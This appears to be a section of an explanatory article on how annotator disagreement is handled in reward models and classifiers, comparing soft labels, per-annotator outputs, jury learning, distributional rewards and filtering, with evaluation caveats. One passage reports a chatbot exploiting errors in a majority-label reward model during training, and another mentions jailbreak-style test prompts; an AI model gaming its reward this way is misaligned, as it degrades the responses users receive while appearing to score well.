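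Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry model less confident but no better at telling which pairs were contested. On MultiPref, its average confidence in its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. Zhang and colleagues measured how well it identified contested pairs with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all the votes. Training on a target of 0.6 for one pair helps with new pairs only if the model learns what made people disagree, and these models apparently hadn't.

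*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label again by training Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels. It also examined how the choice of label affected chatbot training. The results on fixed tests were mixed. With MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and lower accuracy on another (57.1% against 59.3%).

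The two MultiPref models were also about equally good at choosing the best of several responses. But when Fang and colleagues used them to train a chatbot, the model based on majority labels soon made the chatbot's responses worse, which they attribute to the chatbot exploiting errors in the reward model. A larger reward model judged the responses in place of people, so this is only indirect evidence about what users would prefer. It still suggests that a test on fixed responses can miss harm that appears during training.

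### What soft labels recover

Soft labels are the simplest remedy because they change the target and not the model. The main difficulty is collecting enough votes. In a 2019 study of image classifiers, soft labels improved calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), but each image had about 51 labels.

Label smoothing may achieve some of the benefit of soft labels without extra votes. It lowers every target by a fixed amount, for example from 1 to 0.9. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that earlier studies of soft labels had not systematically compared them with label smoothing, so part of the advantage those studies reported may come from making models less confident. However, smoothing cannot show which items people disagree on, because it gives a unanimous vote and a 6–4 split the same target.

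In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested soft labels on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers also trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and averaged those outputs to get its answer.

| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
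|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers about hateful or offensive posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The last row covers posts that every annotator labeled as either hate or offence, but where they disagreed about which. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that neither alternative solves the problem and that teams should change how they collect labels. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, which on most split posts was chosen by two people out of three. By their own argument, those labels are unreliable, so failing to match them is weak evidence against keeping disagreement. The lower confidence is useful if a platform sends uncertain cases to a person.

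Other studies suggest that the gains are real but limited. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) examined how severe people consider cyberbullying. A model that reported the distribution of labels matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested sexism detection in Arabic comments. Soft labels changed which comments the model and annotators agreed on more than how closely they agreed overall. The models' AUROC for finding contested comments was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency method.

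### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not who they were. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept each annotator's labels separate by training a model with a shared core and a small output for each annotator. The core learns from every post, and each output learns only from that person's labels. Developers can then combine the predicted votes however they choose.

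On 27,665 posts labelled for hate speech by 18 people, a single model trained to predict each annotator's label scored an F1 of 59.5 when its predictions were combined by majority vote. A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a model finds with the share of its hate labels that are correct. Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158.4 minutes, and those models scored only 53.5. The predicted votes also predicted which posts would divide people better than the majority-label model's confidence did.

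The method needs many labels from each person. The 18 annotators had averaged about 4,800 each. On the emotion dataset, where some of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 100, the method outperformed the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, by small margins. But this left out the views of 29 people, which the method was meant to preserve. Sparse labels may also explain the poor result on HateXplain, where some outputs could have had as few as 50 posts to learn from.

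### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose whose predicted ratings count. Its model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators and combines their predicted ratings.

Eighteen online community moderators designed juries that included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset implied. These juries changed 14% of the model's classifications. The average error in predicting jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

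The method needs personal information about annotators, which many datasets lack and which teams have to protect. The jurors' votes are also predictions. If only a handful of annotators belong to a group, filling half the seats with that group repeats the same few people's views. Developers should therefore check how many annotators each seat's predicted vote is based on.

### Rewards with a spread

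A distributional reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In its simplest form, it predicts an average and a variance, so it can distinguish a mediocre response from a divisive one with the same average. On MultiPref, a model of this kind by Zhang and colleagues raised the AUROC for identifying contested pairs from 0.458 to 0.615. Its accuracy in predicting annotators' preferences barely changed, from 66.3% to 66.4%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

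Comparisons alone do not determine how large the variance should be. A gap of 0.36 between two averages, with a standard deviation of 1 around each, predicts the same 60–40 split as a gap of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues solved this by adding rough labels of good, normal or bad for individual responses, obtained from another reward model or a language model. With MultiPref, accuracy on the first benchmark rose from the ordinary model's 71.7% to between 78% and 82%, but on the second, at least two of the three versions did worse than the ordinary model. The extra labels also gave the new models information the ordinary one lacked, so the gains may not come from representing disagreement.

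Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional models on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't indicate which standard applied. The researchers then checked how often each model ranked a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

| How the model scored responses | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
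|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average of a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model became safer because of a decision to judge each response by its worst plausible score, not from learning the range alone. This rule gives anyone who objects something close to a veto. That may suit dangerous instructions, but it would favour inoffensive responses when the model writes jokes or political essays.

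Another approach is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small set can closely match the votes on average. In the example with three responses, two models together reproduce the votes on every pair, which no single Bradley–Terry model can do. One ranks A, B, C with a weight of 60%, and the other ranks B, C, A with a weight of 40%. This approach requires training and running a separate chatbot for each reward model.

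### Leaving contested items out

A developer can instead drop contested items and train on the rest. HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement from its original public release. This avoids teaching the model a false consensus, and it also removes errors if the disagreements come from careless work. But users will still ask about contested subjects, and the model's answers will depend on what it learned from easier cases. Dropping every contested pair from MultiPref would also discard 39% of the data.

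If each item has only one vote, a team can't see which items are contested and has to predict which ones are. An AUROC of 0.615 is low for this purpose. If the model's scores for agreed and contested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that catches a third of the contested pairs would also discard about a fifth of the agreed ones.

Zhang and colleagues recommend filtering out divisive prompts mainly in tests where a language model judges general ability. They used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. Removing such prompts makes the test fairer to a chatbot with a consistent policy of refusing. But the test then can't show whether that policy is good, so developers need to examine the removed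 prompts separately.

### Does keeping disagreement only postpone the choice?

A deployed system usually has to act one way. A chatbot can't both state a dose and withhold it, so critics can fairly say that keeping every annotator's vote only postpones the decision. Gordon and colleagues accept much of this, writing that no classifier can please every user and "we have to make a choice". The results on harmful prompts support them, because the range of scores helped only once the researchers had decided how to use it.

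Postponing the choice is still useful when the right decision depends on the setting. A children's service might remove a post if 20% of people find it harmful, while a forum for adults might remove it only if 60% do. Both can use the same predictions if the developer has kept them. A filter trained on majority labels largely loses the difference between 20% and 40%. A chatbot may also be able to avoid picking a side by asking what the user meant or presenting two answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting users choose among chatbots, or selecting one at random in proportion to its support. Random selection may suit story-writing, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to provide a dangerous recipe.

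The argument is weaker for a chatbot trained with a single reward. Training builds a choice of rule into the model, even if the votes are stored. The developer should therefore choose the rule before training and record why. Keeping the votes lets someone else train a different model later, but it does not help the people using the current one.

### The same labels in training and testing

Using majority labels for both training and testing hides these losses. Suppose a test has 1,000 replies. All users agree on 800, but on the other 200, 60% of users always disagree with the other 40%. A filter that has learned the majority's view perfectly scores 100% against majority labels but matches the smaller group on only 80% of replies. Testing on new replies would not reveal this gap if the team also used majority labels for them.

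Real tests can also hide a large loss. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on comment toxicity in which the same classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the score properly accounted for the labels of people outside the majority. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* likewise found that two models with equal accuracy against majority labels could differ greatly in how well they matched the distribution of annotators' answers.

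Such a test can also make a model trained on all the votes look worse than one trained on majority labels. In the example with three responses, the reward model trained on majority labels matches the test's majority labels on all three pairs. The model trained on all the votes ranks B above A, contrary to the majority label, so it scores two out of three. A developer might conclude that majority labels produce a better model, although the higher score shows only that training and testing used the same voting rule.

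A team can detect the loss by keeping individual votes in the test set, even if it trains on single labels. It can then score the system against the distribution of answers and against each group separately. Recruiting different annotators for the test would also help reveal quirks of the people who labelled the training data. But if the team reduces the new votes to majority labels before scoring, the minority's answers will still be missing.
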